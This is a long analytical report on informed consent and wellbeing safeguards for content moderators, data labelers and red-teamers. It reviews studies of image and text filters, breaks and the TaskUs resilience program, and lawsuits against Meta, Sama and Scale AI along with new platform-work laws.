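*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) recommends warning people about offensive content, telling them how their data will be used, and following the practices of review boards even where no board has authority. These recommendations and what workers asked for in Qian's studies suggest five things a worker should receive before she agrees.

| Item | What would be enough | What would not |
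|---|---|---|
| Sample content | A plain description, then real examples that she can choose to open in paid time | A label such as "sensitive content" |
| Known harms | The disorders that researchers have found in similar workers, what remains uncertain, and what treatment the employer will pay for | Advice to seek help if she feels unwell |
| Frequency | The usual and highest number of disturbing items in a shift, with notice before it rises | "You may encounter" disturbing material |
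| Purpose | The type of product, its intended use, and whether it may replace her work | A project code name |
| Refusal | Pay for the time she has worked, with no effect on her rating or future tasks | Permission to leave without pay |

Samples matter because people do not always know their own limits. One worker in *Worker Discretion Advised* did not realize they never wanted to see someone injured until a task showed them a violent fight. But a sample can also be upsetting, so applicants should be able to refuse the job based on the description alone.

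It is easy to understate how often workers will see harmful content. A platform representative suggested telling workers that they had, for example, a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain kind of harmful content, and thought this might persuade more people to do the work. If that figure applies to each item and a labeler reads 200 items in a shift, she would see two harmful items a shift on average, and her chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. Over a month of 22 shifts she would see about 44, which describes the job better than the odds for a single item.

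Workers should also be told the pay before they agree, because they cannot judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing what they will earn. One designer proposed not advertising the extra money for severe tasks, in case it tempted people to ignore the warnings, but experiments on payment give little support for that fear.

Paying workers who leave a task partway need not cost much. If a designer offers 1,000 workers $2 each and 50 of them stop halfway because of the content, paying those 50 a dollar each would cost $50, compared with a budget of $2,000. At least one designer said they would still use the unfinished work.

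In a salaried job, a worker who stops reading violent text would keep her basic pay and any bonus already earned, but not necessarily future bonuses for reading it. The employer would also need to offer her other work. The same platform representative suggested a choice between one harmful question and five extra harmless ones for the same total pay. That is better than no choice, but a worker who refuses the harmful question has to work longer for the same money.

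A worker's access to future tasks is harder to protect. Platforms use quality scores to decide who gets work, and a worker who fears that an unfinished task will lower her score may continue even when the designer has promised to pay her if she stops. The designer cannot remove that fear without the platform, which would have to exclude from her score any task she left because of its content, and tell her so before she starts.

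## Tests of wellbeing safeguards

Safety engineers rank protections by how little they rely on the worker. They prefer to remove the hazard, then to reduce contact with it, then to change how people work, and only as a last resort to give each worker protective equipment. A factory should replace a toxic solvent before it hands out masks, since masks leak and people take them off. In data work, an employer can remove harmful material, blur or soften it, limit how long each person sees it, or offer counseling and training in how to cope. Pendse and colleagues compare mental health support for red-teamers to firefighters' protective gear, which would make it a last resort in the engineers' ranking.

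### Removing the material

Software can spare people from seeing some material. For example, a platform can compare each upload with a database of known child abuse images and delete any match before a person opens it. New or ambiguous material is harder to screen automatically. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites X's 2024 figures, in which software alone handled only 0.25 percent of the more than two million hateful posts the company removed. That figure reflects X's practice at the time and is a poor guide to what newer models could do.

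Removing material can also make the job worse for the people who remain. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 flagged posts are disturbing, so a moderator who reviews 200 posts a shift sees about 20 disturbing ones. The company then installs a filter that handles 80 percent of the harmless posts but only half of the disturbing ones, leaving 230 posts, 50 of them disturbing. Total exposure halves and the company needs fewer moderators, but one who still reviews 200 posts a shift now sees about 43 disturbing ones, more than twice as many as before. Pendse and colleagues expect something similar in red-teaming, where automated testing may leave people with the most extreme cases.

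### Blurred and grayscale images

Meta lets Facebook moderators use grayscale and blurring. Color, especially red, tends to increase emotional arousal, so a moderator might react less strongly to a wound shown in grayscale. Blurring hides the wound.

Early tests of image filters gave mixed results. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), a blurring filter reduced the negative feelings people reported while viewing an image by 26 percent on average, but made the images much harder to interpret. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, review two other experiments. In one, working moderators saw unaltered images for two weeks and then grayscale or blurred ones for two more. Grayscale increased their positive feelings, while blurring reduced them and frustrated the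 moderators. Neither changed negative feelings. In the other, mock moderators who could adjust the blur with a slider felt more positive than people who saw the original images, but those with a fixed blur did not.

Lewitzka and colleagues recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned 309 of them to see 32 images in color, in grayscale or blurred. Each person saw only one format, which avoided the risk that people who saw altered images after ordinary ones might expect to feel better and answer accordingly. Twenty-four of the images showed disturbing subjects such as dead bodies, torture and animal abuse. Participants decided whether each image broke rules modeled on Facebook's and, if so, which rule.

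Before and after the task, participants rated ten positive and ten negative moods and answered six questions about anxiety. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to them involuntarily. Such intrusive memories can worsen other PTSD symptoms.

The task made people feel worse, and the format made no detectable difference to their mood or anxiety. The mood and anxiety results were roughly 17 to 25 times more likely if the format had no effect than if it had one (a comparison known as a Bayes factor). People who saw blurred images had 42 percent more intrusive memories than people who saw the originals, but this estimate is less precise, with a confidence interval from 6 percent fewer to 112 percent more. Participants said they had put a lot of effort into imagining what the blur concealed, which might explain why it did not help,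 but the experiment could not test this.

In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, as Facebook's moderators can. Seventy percent chose the original images, and half of those said they wanted to judge accurately. People who chose altered images again did not differ significantly from the others in mood, anxiety or number of intrusive memories, but they found their memories more distressing. Still, two-thirds of those who chose grayscale believed it had softened the images. The comparison between these groups is weaker than the randomized one, because people sensitive to gore are more likely to choose a filter and might have felt even worse without it.

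Neither format seemed to reduce accuracy. On 14 images that clearly broke the rules, every group in both experiments averaged between 13.4 and 13.7 correct answers. But the test was easy because the researchers had picked images that people agreed about in every format, and they also excluded participants who got more than three wrong. A blurred picture in which someone might be bleeding would be a harder test, and closer to the cases that platforms send to people.

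The experiments also differ from the job in other ways. Only about 6 percent of the participants had ever moderated content. All participants saw 32 images without strict time limits, whereas a moderator may review 700 to 2,000 items a day. The blur was fixed, so the results do not rule out a benefit from a slider that lets moderators adjust it. The results suggest that Meta should test the tools on moderators before relying on them for protection.

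### Softened text

Because blurring text makes it unreadable, Park and colleagues built HateBuffer, a program that instead hides which group a comment attacks and replaces offensive words with milder ones. They asked 80 people in South Korea, in four groups of 20, to review 100 news comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the original comments, one saw them with the target hidden, and one saw the milder wording. The fourth group saw comments with both changes and could click to reveal the original.

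Afterwards, mood was worse and fatigue was higher in all four groups. On a scale from −24 to 24 that subtracts negative feelings from positive ones, average scores fell from between 10 and 12 to between −0.3 and 2.7, with no significant difference between the groups. Yet people who saw altered comments rated them as less hateful, and three-quarters of those who judged the milder wording said it had protected their mental wellbeing. With only 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But in both this experiment and the grayscale one, people believed in a safeguard that had no measurable effect on their mood, so a vendor should not cite its workers' praise as proof that a filter works.

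The groups were about equally accurate, at 75 to 80 percent, but people who read the milder wording took 26 minutes on average, compared with 18 for those who read the originals. At that pace, they would review about 69 comments in the time the other group took to review 100. A moderator with a fixed quota would have to rush, turn the tool off or miss her target.

### Breaks, limits and rotation

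Breaks do not always work as intended. *Awe Versus Aww* (Cook, Cai and Wohn, 2022) tested whether pleasant pictures would make them more restful. The study recruited 387 people through Mechanical Turk, nearly all of whom had moderated content before. They spent about 45 minutes looking for posts that contained sexism, racism or threats, with a 30-second break after every 20 posts. During each break they saw the words "Take a break!", either alone or with a picture of a baby animal or a beautiful landscape.

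Among moderators with more than two years' experience, those who saw pictures reported more fatigue and emotional distress afterwards than those who saw only the words. The effect on distress was fairly large (*d* = 0.64 for animals and 0.77 for landscapes). Less experienced moderators showed no such effect. Cook and colleagues conclude that the pictures also raised stress, but the difference between the groups on their separate stress questionnaire fell just short of statistical significance.

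They suggest that experienced moderators have compassion fatigue, or exhaustion from caring for others, and that a kitten reminds them of the innocence they are trying to protect. The result is also open to doubt because the survey software failed to assign people at random, so participants picked one of three links, and nobody measured their mood beforehand. Park and colleagues mention another experiment in which cheerful videos during breaks reduced negative emotions in people labeling footage of car accidents. Until someone settles the matter, a plain break seems safer.

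Limits on daily exposure are supposed to let people recover before they see more. Gauthier and colleagues recommend them, although hours of exposure did not reliably predict symptoms in their data, perhaps because employers had already capped them. If everyone in a study works under a cap, the data cannot show how much worse they would be without it, or whether it is low enough. The evidence that a supportive workplace culture protects workers is no better. In the American sample, which combined moderators with data labelers and technical support workers, people who rated their workplace's culture poorly were more depressed when they gave the ratings, but the ratings did not predict depression three months later.

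Rotation, which Spence and DeMarco recommend, moves people between disturbing and harmless material. In their survey, only moderators with daily exposure were clearly worse off. A company with enough violent material to occupy ten people every day could assign the same ten people, or rotate fifty who each spend one day a week on it. If only daily exposure is harmful, rotation could prevent most of the harm. If every item does a little damage, rotation spreads the same damage over more people. Rotation also makes it more likely that someone especially vulnerable will see the material. The survey cannot show which is true, and nobody seems to have tested rotation in an experiment.

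Some employers adjust the work to the person. In interviews for *Impact of Traumatic Material on Professionals in Analytical and Secondary Investigative Roles*, 13 people who analyze traumatic material in criminal justice said their managers were flexible when a case came too close to their own experiences. Eighteen found a psychological assessment every six months helpful. The interviews show what these workers value, but they did not measure whether it protected anyone's wellbeing.

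### Counseling and coping

At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, about two-thirds of moderators used the wellbeing service. Users had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than non-users, but no less general distress. Sixty-one percent of the moderators surveyed said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40 percent thought it improved their mental health. The survey cannot show how much the service helped. People who feel worse may be more likely to see a counselor, which would hide some of the benefit, while people who are already coping well may find it easier to ask for help, which would exaggerate it.

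Pendse and colleagues describe why many moderators avoid counselors. Some fear that the counselor will report them to their employer, some worry about traumatizing the counselor, and some would rather leave work at work. Contractors may also lack health insurance. One moderator turned to permanent staff at her firm to cover the cost of a psychiatric appointment. In an earlier survey, talking to colleagues was associated with less distress, but using mental health services was not. Pendse and colleagues therefore suggest paying current and former moderators to support red-teamers.

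They also suggest that red-teamers use a separate username or chat program when they play an attacker, and meet afterwards to discuss how it felt. A professional organization modeled on the American actors' union could bargain for time to do this. Companies could regularly tell red-teamers which safety features resulted from their work. Nobody has tested these ideas on red-teamers. Reporting the safety features would at least be cheap, and would show red-teamers whether the company was acting on what they found.

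### The TaskUs resilience program

The longest study of a coping program comes from TaskUs, an American outsourcing company. Its moderators attend regular paid sessions during their shifts to practice calming themselves and controlling their attention. Licensed mental health professionals and trained coaches run the sessions, which have themes such as music, visual games and "inner speech". The practice is meant to prepare moderators to use these skills before distress builds up.

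*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* follows 311 TaskUs moderators, most of them in Southeast Asia. The company surveyed its staff every six months for 18 months, and the researchers grouped the answers by how long each person had worked there. Only 131 people took a third survey, on average 13.6 months into the job.

| Average score of the 131 moderators with three surveys | About 2 months in the job | About 8 months | About 14 months |
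|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10–50) | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
| Burnout (10–50) | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Satisfaction from helping others (10–50) | 45.2 | 44.6 | 43.6 |
| Resilience (0–40) | 35.7 | 35.1 | 34.9 |

Between the first and last surveys, burnout rose and satisfaction and resilience fell, all by small but statistically significant amounts. Secondary traumatic stress, the program's main target, did not rise significantly, which the researchers call a critical finding that underlines the program's protective effect. But the published figures imply a confidence interval from a fall of about 0.7 points to a rise of about 2.7, so the stress may still have risen. The scores also became more spread out, which would happen if a few people got much worse while most stayed the same.

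The results for general stress look less reassuring. The average score rose from 12.0 at the first measurement to 15.1 at the last, moving from the range the researchers label low to the one they label moderate. They added this questionnaire partway through, so the averages come from partly different people, and nobody had both a first and a last score.

The study had no control group, so it cannot show how the same moderators would have fared without the program. The researchers argue that it would be unethical to withhold support from people at known risk. That objection would not apply to a comparison between two programs, which they suggest for future research. Instead, they point out that the moderators had higher resilience scores than ambulance crews and American combat troops.

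However, TaskUs had screened its recruits with a test meant to predict who would do well and who might develop secondary traumatic stress. The moderators' high resilience may therefore reflect whom the company hired. They had also been in the job for two months on average at the first survey, so the baseline would already include any harm from the first weeks.

Attrition could have made the results look better too. Of the 311 moderators, 180 did not complete a third survey. Some had left the company, some had declined to answer, and others had joined too late, but the researchers could not tell how many were in each group. At the second survey, these 180 people averaged 22.3 for secondary traumatic stress and 19.4 for burnout, compared with 20.4 and 17.7 for those who later completed a third. The study included only people who had taken the second survey, so anyone who quit before then is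 missing.

All six researchers worked for TaskUs, which sells moderation services and has an interest in showing that its staff are safe. They had no role in running the program, and they reported unfavorable changes as well as favorable ones. They also promised moderators that their answers would not affect their jobs, but someone who depends on the job may still hesitate to tell her employer that it is making her ill. The study is reasonable evidence that moderators who pass the screening and stay for a year do not, on average, get much worse, but very weak evidence that the program is the reason.

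### Productivity targets and union demands

Most safeguards take time, which workers with productivity targets may not have. The Meta moderator in Nairobi who had 55 seconds for each decision would fall about 65 decisions behind during an hour with a counselor, unless her employer reduced her target. The labelers on the OpenAI project told Perrigo that they rarely saw counselors because of the pressure to be productive, and one said that managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. In 2019 The Verge reported that Cognizant gave Facebook moderators in Phoenix nine minutes a day of "wellness time" to use when they felt traumatized. At TaskUs, the sessions took place in paid time and attendance was 80 to 90 percent. That suggests many moderators will use support if they can do so in paid time, although some may have felt obliged to attend.

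In 2025, moderators' unions from several countries formed the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators and published safety standards. The unions demand limits on exposure to traumatic material, an end to unrealistic quotas, living wages, and the right to bargain collectively. They also want counseling to be available at any hour and to continue for at least two years after a moderator leaves.

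TaskUs comes closest to meeting these demands in the support it offers during working hours. Its researchers report no cap on exposure, and they could not group moderators by the severity of what they saw because even teams with milder queues sometimes received harmful material. They also don't mention productivity targets or care for former workers, though a paper about a training program might omit these anyway. Sama said workers on the OpenAI project had easy access to therapy and modest targets, but the workers disputed both claims. The vendors mostly describe help for individuals, while the unions also want to change the amount of harmful work and its pace. A vendor may be unable to make those changes alone if its client decides how much material needs reviewing and how quickly.

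### How safeguards affect consent

Reducing exposure changes what a worker is agreeing to. Suppose Grace reads 200 violent texts a day and has a one in ten risk of a lasting trauma disorder, and that this risk is proportional to the number of texts she reads. If the vendor cut her texts to 100 a day, her risk would fall to one in twenty. She would need the job as much as before, but taking it would be less risky. On present evidence, a vendor could not promise her any such reduction from blurring images or softening text.

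Counseling alone does not change the texts a moderator has to read or make it easier to refuse them. Treatment may shorten an illness or make it less severe, which is a good reason to provide it. But an employer cannot tell an applicant that counseling makes the job safer, because no study has shown that it prevents moderators from becoming ill.

An opt-out without a penalty lets workers withdraw consent they have already given, but there is little evidence on how people would use one. In the South Korean red-teaming experiment, where participants kept their full pay if they stopped, only one of 20 ended the task early. But that was a single 45-minute session, and people might decide differently after months of exposure. A salaried labeler would also need harmless work to move to, and a performance target adjusted so that the transfer did not count against her.

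Extra pay for harmful work makes it harder to let workers leave that work without a penalty. In Nairobi, anyone who stopped reading explicit texts lost the $70 monthly bonus. A vendor could partly solve this by continuing the bonus for a few months after a worker transfers. Three months would cost the vendor $210 per worker and give workers time to find other income before their pay fell.

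## Court cases and laws on workers' consent

Labor law often requires employers to provide counseling, breaks and transfers, even if the worker has agreed to go without them. Data workers can rely on these protections only if they count as someone's employees, and the two sides in the largest lawsuits disagree about who employs them.

### Consent in contract law and in labor law

Contract law generally holds adults to what they sign. A court may release someone who signed because of fraud or an illegitimate threat, but usually not someone who signed because she badly needed the money. Labor law gives a worker's signature less weight. For example, Kenya's Employment Act sets minimum terms and voids any agreement to give them up. Kenya's Occupational Safety and Health Act requires whoever runs a workplace to protect the people who work there, and a signed form does not remove that duty.

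One reason for this rule is that workers compete for jobs. If they could waive their right to safe conditions, a vendor could ask every applicant to do so, and the applicants who most needed the job would agree. The others would then have to accept the same terms or lose the job to them. Another reason is that the employer usually knows more about the hazard and has more power to reduce it.

The rule allows dangerous work. A diver can consent to the danger that remains after her employer has taken proper precautions, but she cannot excuse the employer from taking them. Similarly, a vendor may ask a moderator to watch violent videos, which nobody can make harmless, but it must still take reasonable steps to protect her. Some workers might prefer higher pay to better precautions, and under the rule they cannot make that trade. Losing that option would matter more if moderators knew how much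 risk they would be accepting.

Employers in Britain once had a strong defense against injured workers' claims in the argument that anyone who knew of a danger and kept working had accepted it. The House of Lords weakened this defense in *Smith v Baker* (1891), where a stone fell on a laborer who had kept drilling rock while a crane swung stones over his head. The judges held that he had known of the risk without agreeing to bear it. In *Bowater v Rowley Regis Corporation* (1944), a foreman ordered a carter to take out a horse that both men knew was likely to bolt. Lord Justice Scott said that a man is truly willing only if he can choose freely, with full knowledge and no feeling of constraint. That test is stricter than most philosophical accounts of consent, but the judges used it only to decide who should pay for an injury.

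Independent contractors have less protection than employees. An American employee who is hurt at work can normally claim workers' compensation, which pays whether or not she accepted the risk, although some states exclude purely psychological injuries. A contractor usually has to sue for negligence, and the company can argue that she knowingly took the risk. A clear warning therefore improves a contractor's consent but weakens her claim if she becomes ill. An employee faces less of this tradeoff because her employer owes her both a warning and reasonable precautions.

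### The Kenyan petitions

Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, after he tried to organize a union. In May 2022 he petitioned Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court on behalf of himself and other current and former moderators. His allegations included human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*.

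Motaung sued Meta as well as Sama. In *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited t/a Sama & 2 others* (2023), Justice Jacob Gakeri summarized Motaung's argument that Meta was his true employer because it supplied his tools and controlled every part of his work. Meta replied that it had no contract with him and did no business in Kenya, and that the court therefore had no power over it. Sama said it had dismissed him lawfully and that he could not sue on behalf of people he had not named. Gakeri kept Meta in the case but ruled that Motaung needed permission to serve court papers on it abroad. Motaung got that permission in January 2024, 20 months after filing the petition.

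In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop moderating content, which put 260 moderators out of work. Forty-three of them filed a second petition in March, and more than 130 others joined later. They called the redundancies a sham and said the companies were retaliating for Motaung's lawsuit. They also alleged that Meta had told its new vendor, Majorel, not to hire former Sama workers.

In April a judge rejected Meta's objection to the court's jurisdiction in this case too. *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), a later ruling on the moderators' request for temporary orders, sets out the companies' replies. Sama said it had chosen to concentrate on data annotation and was abolishing every moderator's job. Majorel said it set its own hiring criteria. Meta said it had no role in the redundancies and no influence over them. But a Sama executive said under oath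 that Sama had postponed the moderators' last day at Meta's request, so that the new vendor could finish setting up. This suggests that Meta had some influence over when the moderators' jobs ended, though it does not prove that Meta was their employer.

In that ruling, on June 2, 2023, Justice Byram Ongaya found that Meta was the moderators' "primary or principal" employer and that Sama was its agent. He reasoned that Meta owned the work, provided the software, set the rules, monitored performance digitally and determined the pay, while Sama recruited and trained the moderators and provided their workspace. He ordered the companies to keep the moderators in their jobs until trial, replace "wellness counselling" with proper medical and psychiatric care, and protect the migrants among them from deportation.

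Foxglove (2023), which supports the moderators, announced that Facebook was now legally responsible for them and said it believed the ruling was the first of its kind in the world. That August, Meta agreed to mediation under a former Kenyan chief justice, but the talks failed, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of buying time. In December another judge refused to hold Meta in contempt over the moderators' unpaid wages. According to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023), he found that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" breached the court's order.

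### What the appeal judges decided

On September 20, 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal issued two judgments. In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), the judges refused to remove Meta from either case. They held that whether Meta does business in Kenya and whether it employed the moderators were questions of fact that a court could answer only after a full hearing.

In *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), the same three judges set aside Ongaya's ruling "in its entirety", along with his orders on jobs, medical care and immigration. They wrote that he had decided disputed facts as if he were giving a final judgment. At that early stage, he should have asked only whether the moderators had a plausible case, whether they would suffer harm that money could not repair, and which side would lose more from a temporary order.

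So no Kenyan finding that Meta employed the moderators remains in force. The judges did not find that Ongaya was wrong about who the employer was, and his reasoning could still persuade a trial judge. He also treated an employer's duties as separate from the safety duties of whoever owns the work or the workplace, which here could include the digital workspace. On that view, Meta might owe the moderators a safe system of work even if only Sama employed them.

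*Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (Muthoni, 2024) reported both judgments, but other accounts are easy to misread. Nothias calls the appeal a significant blow to Meta and repeats a judge's finding that Meta was the "true employer", but doesn't mention that the appeal judges had set that finding aside.

The size of the claim is also unclear. DW reported that the moderators wanted $1.6 billion. Nothias attributes a demand for 1.6 billion to a separate lawsuit, in which victims of online hate during Ethiopia's civil war are seeking a restitution fund. Majorel's lawyer told the appeal judges that the moderators were claiming 1 million shillings (roughly $8,000) each.

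### The cases in 2026

The cases have moved slowly since the appeal. In February 2026 the labor court postponed its rulings in both petitions. Kiana Monique Arendse, the lead petitioner in the second case, said the long dispute had made it harder for her to find work and support her family, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026).

In April the court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to answer questions about an affidavit, or sworn written statement, that she had filed for the company. The moderators say it is misleading, partly because it states that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them. The court also called people who had filed affidavits for Sama and for Kenya's workplace safety authorities, and it refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition. The order was procedural and decided only that the moderators'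 lawyers could question the companies' witnesses before a judge relied on their affidavits. The court did not find that Meta or Sama had done anything wrong, though Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* describes the order as a setback for Meta.

News came in August that 30 other former moderators were claiming 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama, or 120 million each. That is more than 100 times what Majorel's lawyer said each moderator in the earlier case was claiming. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that one of the 30, code-named MAE, accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not "toe the line".

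In November the moderators were still waiting for a judgment on their main claims, and Sama was selling its assets. Perrigo learned of the liquidation from a letter to Sama's creditors. If the moderators win only against Sama, they may have to compete with those creditors for whatever is left. Whether they receive any money could therefore depend on whether Meta was also their employer.

The Oversight Lab, a human rights group that studies technology companies in Africa, has called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports the group's complaint that workers have to pursue a contractor because they cannot reach the company that benefits from their labor.

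A similar dispute has begun in Spain, where the outsourcing company Telus dismissed 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended. The main unions agreed to the terms, but a smaller union, FIST, has sued Telus and Meta to cancel the dismissals, which it calls retaliation. More than half of the workers had already started legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). As in Kenya, the plaintiff is trying to hold the client responsible for dismissals that the vendor formally made.

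### Forced labor, trafficking and migrant status

The Kenyan petitioners also allege forced labor and human trafficking. The International Labour Organization's 1930 convention defines forced labor as work that someone does under threat of a penalty and has not offered to do voluntarily. Kenya's trafficking law covers anyone who uses means such as force, deception or abuse of vulnerability to recruit or transport a person for exploitation. If a recruiter used any of those means, the victim's consent to the exploitation is no defense. Poverty alone does not make a bad job forced labor or trafficking, so the moderators have to prove more than financial need.

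Mahlet Yilma Lemma's affidavit is the most detailed account of recruitment in the 2023 ruling. In April 2019, while living in Ethiopia, she saw that Sama wanted Amharic-speaking call center agents in Nairobi. It offered at least $500 a month, a work permit, a flight and a month's accommodation. Applicants had to be ready to move within ten days. Interviewers asked what she found offensive on social media, which seemed odd for a call center job. Her offer letter, dated April 23, called her a "Content Moderator", a term she did not understand. She flew to Nairobi four days later and learned during training what the work involved.

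Sama disputes much of what Lemma and the other moderators swore:

| Issue | Moderators' account | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What recruits knew | Offer letters did not explain the work or mention Facebook | Letters named the job, and recruits saw samples in training and could turn the job down |
| Pace | At most 60 seconds an item, and 500 to 1,000 items a day | Nobody had to finish in 60 seconds, and speed played no part in dismissals |
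| Counseling | Counselors lacked proper qualifications and mostly just listened | Accredited counselors were available at any time and saw moderators every two weeks |
| Medical insurance | Barely enough to pay for real treatment | Up to 1 million shillings in hospital and 50,000 outside it, which nobody was known to have used up |
| Illness | The work caused lasting insomnia and other harm | Neither Sama nor the job caused any illness |

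Sama points out that 1,000 items at 60 seconds each would take more than 16 hours, but 500 would take a little over eight, which fits a normal shift. The insurance limit for outpatient care matters most because people usually receive trauma therapy as outpatients, and that limit of 50,000 shillings is less than $400.

Both sides gave sworn accounts, which carry more weight than statements to a journalist, but nobody had cross-examined the witnesses when Ongaya ruled. The medical evidence was also thin. Sama's lawyer told the appeal judges that the moderators had produced only one medical report, about one person's insomnia. The PTSD diagnoses of 144 claimants came later, and a trial court would still have to decide whether the work had caused their illness.

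Even if Sama's account of recruitment is right, its warning came late for migrants. Lemma had already left her country when the trainers showed her what moderation involved. A Kenyan who quit during training would have lost a job, but Lemma would also have lost her reason to be in Kenya and probably her permit to stay. Describing the work honestly beforehand would have taken Sama very little effort and let her decide before she left home.

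The moderators still depended on Sama after they started work. Many were foreigners whose permits were tied to their jobs. Some were refugees who said they had relied on Sama to renew their papers, which then expired. Lemma said her identity document expired in September 2022 after Sama repeatedly promised to renew it. Political instability kept her from returning to Ethiopia. Some Ethiopian moderators also feared revenge at home from warlords whose posts they had removed.

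Sama replied that its contracts covered foreign workers' flights home and that anyone who arranged their own immigration status could stay. Meta's lawyer argued that only the immigration department can issue permits. Both points are relevant to who could have fixed the problem, but they are little help to a worker who cannot safely go home and has no other employer to sponsor her.

This dependence could affect a worker's consent without anyone threatening her, if she already knows that resigning would lead to deportation. It is less clear whether this counts as the threat of a penalty in the legal sense, because the state would deport her, not Sama. The argument that this was forced labor would be stronger if Sama had deliberately let workers' papers expire to keep them at work. In their application for interim orders, the moderators blamed negligence, which would be a serious failure but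 would not show that Sama meant to trap anyone.

Lemma stayed for nearly four years, long after she knew what the work involved. By the reasoning in *Smith v Baker*, this shows that she knew of the risk, but not necessarily that she consented to it. The length of her stay is still relevant, because someone who had a realistic way to leave and kept choosing the job would have a weaker claim that Sama forced her to do it.

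### Scale AI and the contractor defense

In January 2025 a group of American contractors sued Scale AI in federal court in California. The work at issue in the case, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, is closer to red-teaming and preference labeling than the work in the Kenyan petitions. The contractors allege that Scale misled them about the work when it recruited them, and that they then had to write and assess disturbing prompts about violence and abuse, including child abuse, without proper psychological support. They also allege that the work caused PTSD and other harm, and that Scale retaliated against people who asked for counseling. They want damages, new safety standards and a fund to monitor workers' health.

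The contractors also argue that Scale should have classified them as employees. Scale denied the claims and said it would defend itself. It told the news site TechCrunch that it warns workers about sensitive content in advance, lets them opt out at any time and offers health and wellness programs. It also said it does not accept projects that may include child sexual abuse material.

Scale's reply resembles the old defense that a worker who knows of a danger has accepted it, except that Scale also says workers could opt out. To judge how strong this defense is, a court would need facts that the company's statement does not settle: when the warnings appeared, how specific they were, and whether someone who opted out still received other tasks. If opting out left a contractor with no work for the rest of the week, she would have had to choose between disturbing prompts and no income.

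The alleged misdescription would matter whether the worker was a contractor or an employee, because even a contractor can accept only the risks she knows about, and the company allegedly concealed some. Employee status would matter more if the warnings proved adequate, because an employee could argue that Scale owed her precautions as well as information. However, the complaint gives only the contractors' allegations, which are not findings.

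### Facebook's American settlement

Facebook settled an earlier American case before trial. Selena Scola, a former moderator in California, sued in 2018 and said the work had given her PTSD. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to a group of about 11,250 current and former moderators who had worked for its vendors in California, Arizona, Texas and Florida since 2015.

Each moderator was to receive at least $1,000 without having to prove an illness. Those with a diagnosis could claim more, up to $50,000 in the worst cases. The total came to about $4,600 per person before legal fees. Someone who needed months of therapy and could not work might lose far more than that.

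The settlement also required vendors to screen applicants for emotional resilience, give moderators access to weekly sessions with a licensed mental health professional, and offer monthly group therapy. Facebook agreed to mute videos by default and show them in black and white. Later experiments with still images found that grayscale did not measurably improve mood, so the counseling may have helped moderators more than the software changes.

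Facebook did not admit wrongdoing, and no court decided whether moderation had caused the illnesses. The $52 million does not measure the harm or Facebook's responsibility for it, because a company may settle a weak case to avoid expense and bad publicity, or settle a strong one for little money when the plaintiffs cannot wait. The settlement shows that Facebook could pay for better support at its vendors when it chose to, although it argues that the vendors alone employ the moderators. Moderators in Nairobi received nothing from the settlement, and Motaung's petition asks for support similar to what Facebook provides in other countries.

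### New rules for platform work

The European Union's Platform Work Directive makes it easier for some data workers to prove that they are employees. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law. If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law must presume she is its employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive covers online tasks as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and it applies to work done in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere.

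Platforms must also tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. For workers who count as employees, platforms must assess the psychological risks of these systems and may not use them to pressure workers unduly. These rules could help a labeler who keeps reading violent text because she fears that software will lower her score.

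But the directive does not require a platform to describe violent material in advance, limit how much a worker sees or pay her when she leaves a task because of its content. It does not set a minimum wage for labeling. It gives no rights to someone doing the same tasks in Nairobi for a European client. Moderators in an outsourcing company's office would also gain little from the presumption, because nobody disputes that they are employees. They need to know whether the client is also responsible for them. On that point, the directive requires member states to protect people who work through intermediaries as well as those whom platforms hire directly.

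An international agreement could reach further. In 2025 the International Labour Conference, where governments, employers and unions meet each year to set the International Labour Organization's standards, decided to prepare a convention and an accompanying recommendation on platform work. It scheduled the final discussion for June 2026. The draft covered workers whether or not they were employees, which would help crowdworkers whom platforms treat as contractors. But a convention binds only the countries that ratify it and a recommendation is not binding, so adopting these texts would not by itself give a Kenyan labeler a right she could enforce in court.

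Some Kenyan politicians have tried to move the law in the opposite direction. A 2024 Senate bill proposed to make outsourcing firms responsible for their employees' claims and shield the firms' clients from them. That December, President William Ruto told a public meeting that the government had changed the law so that nobody would take outsourcing companies to court again, although the bill had not yet passed. Supporters can argue that foreign clients will not bring jobs to a country where they might have to answer for another company's staff. That is a real concern in a city where more than 1,000 people lost their jobs when one contract was canceled.

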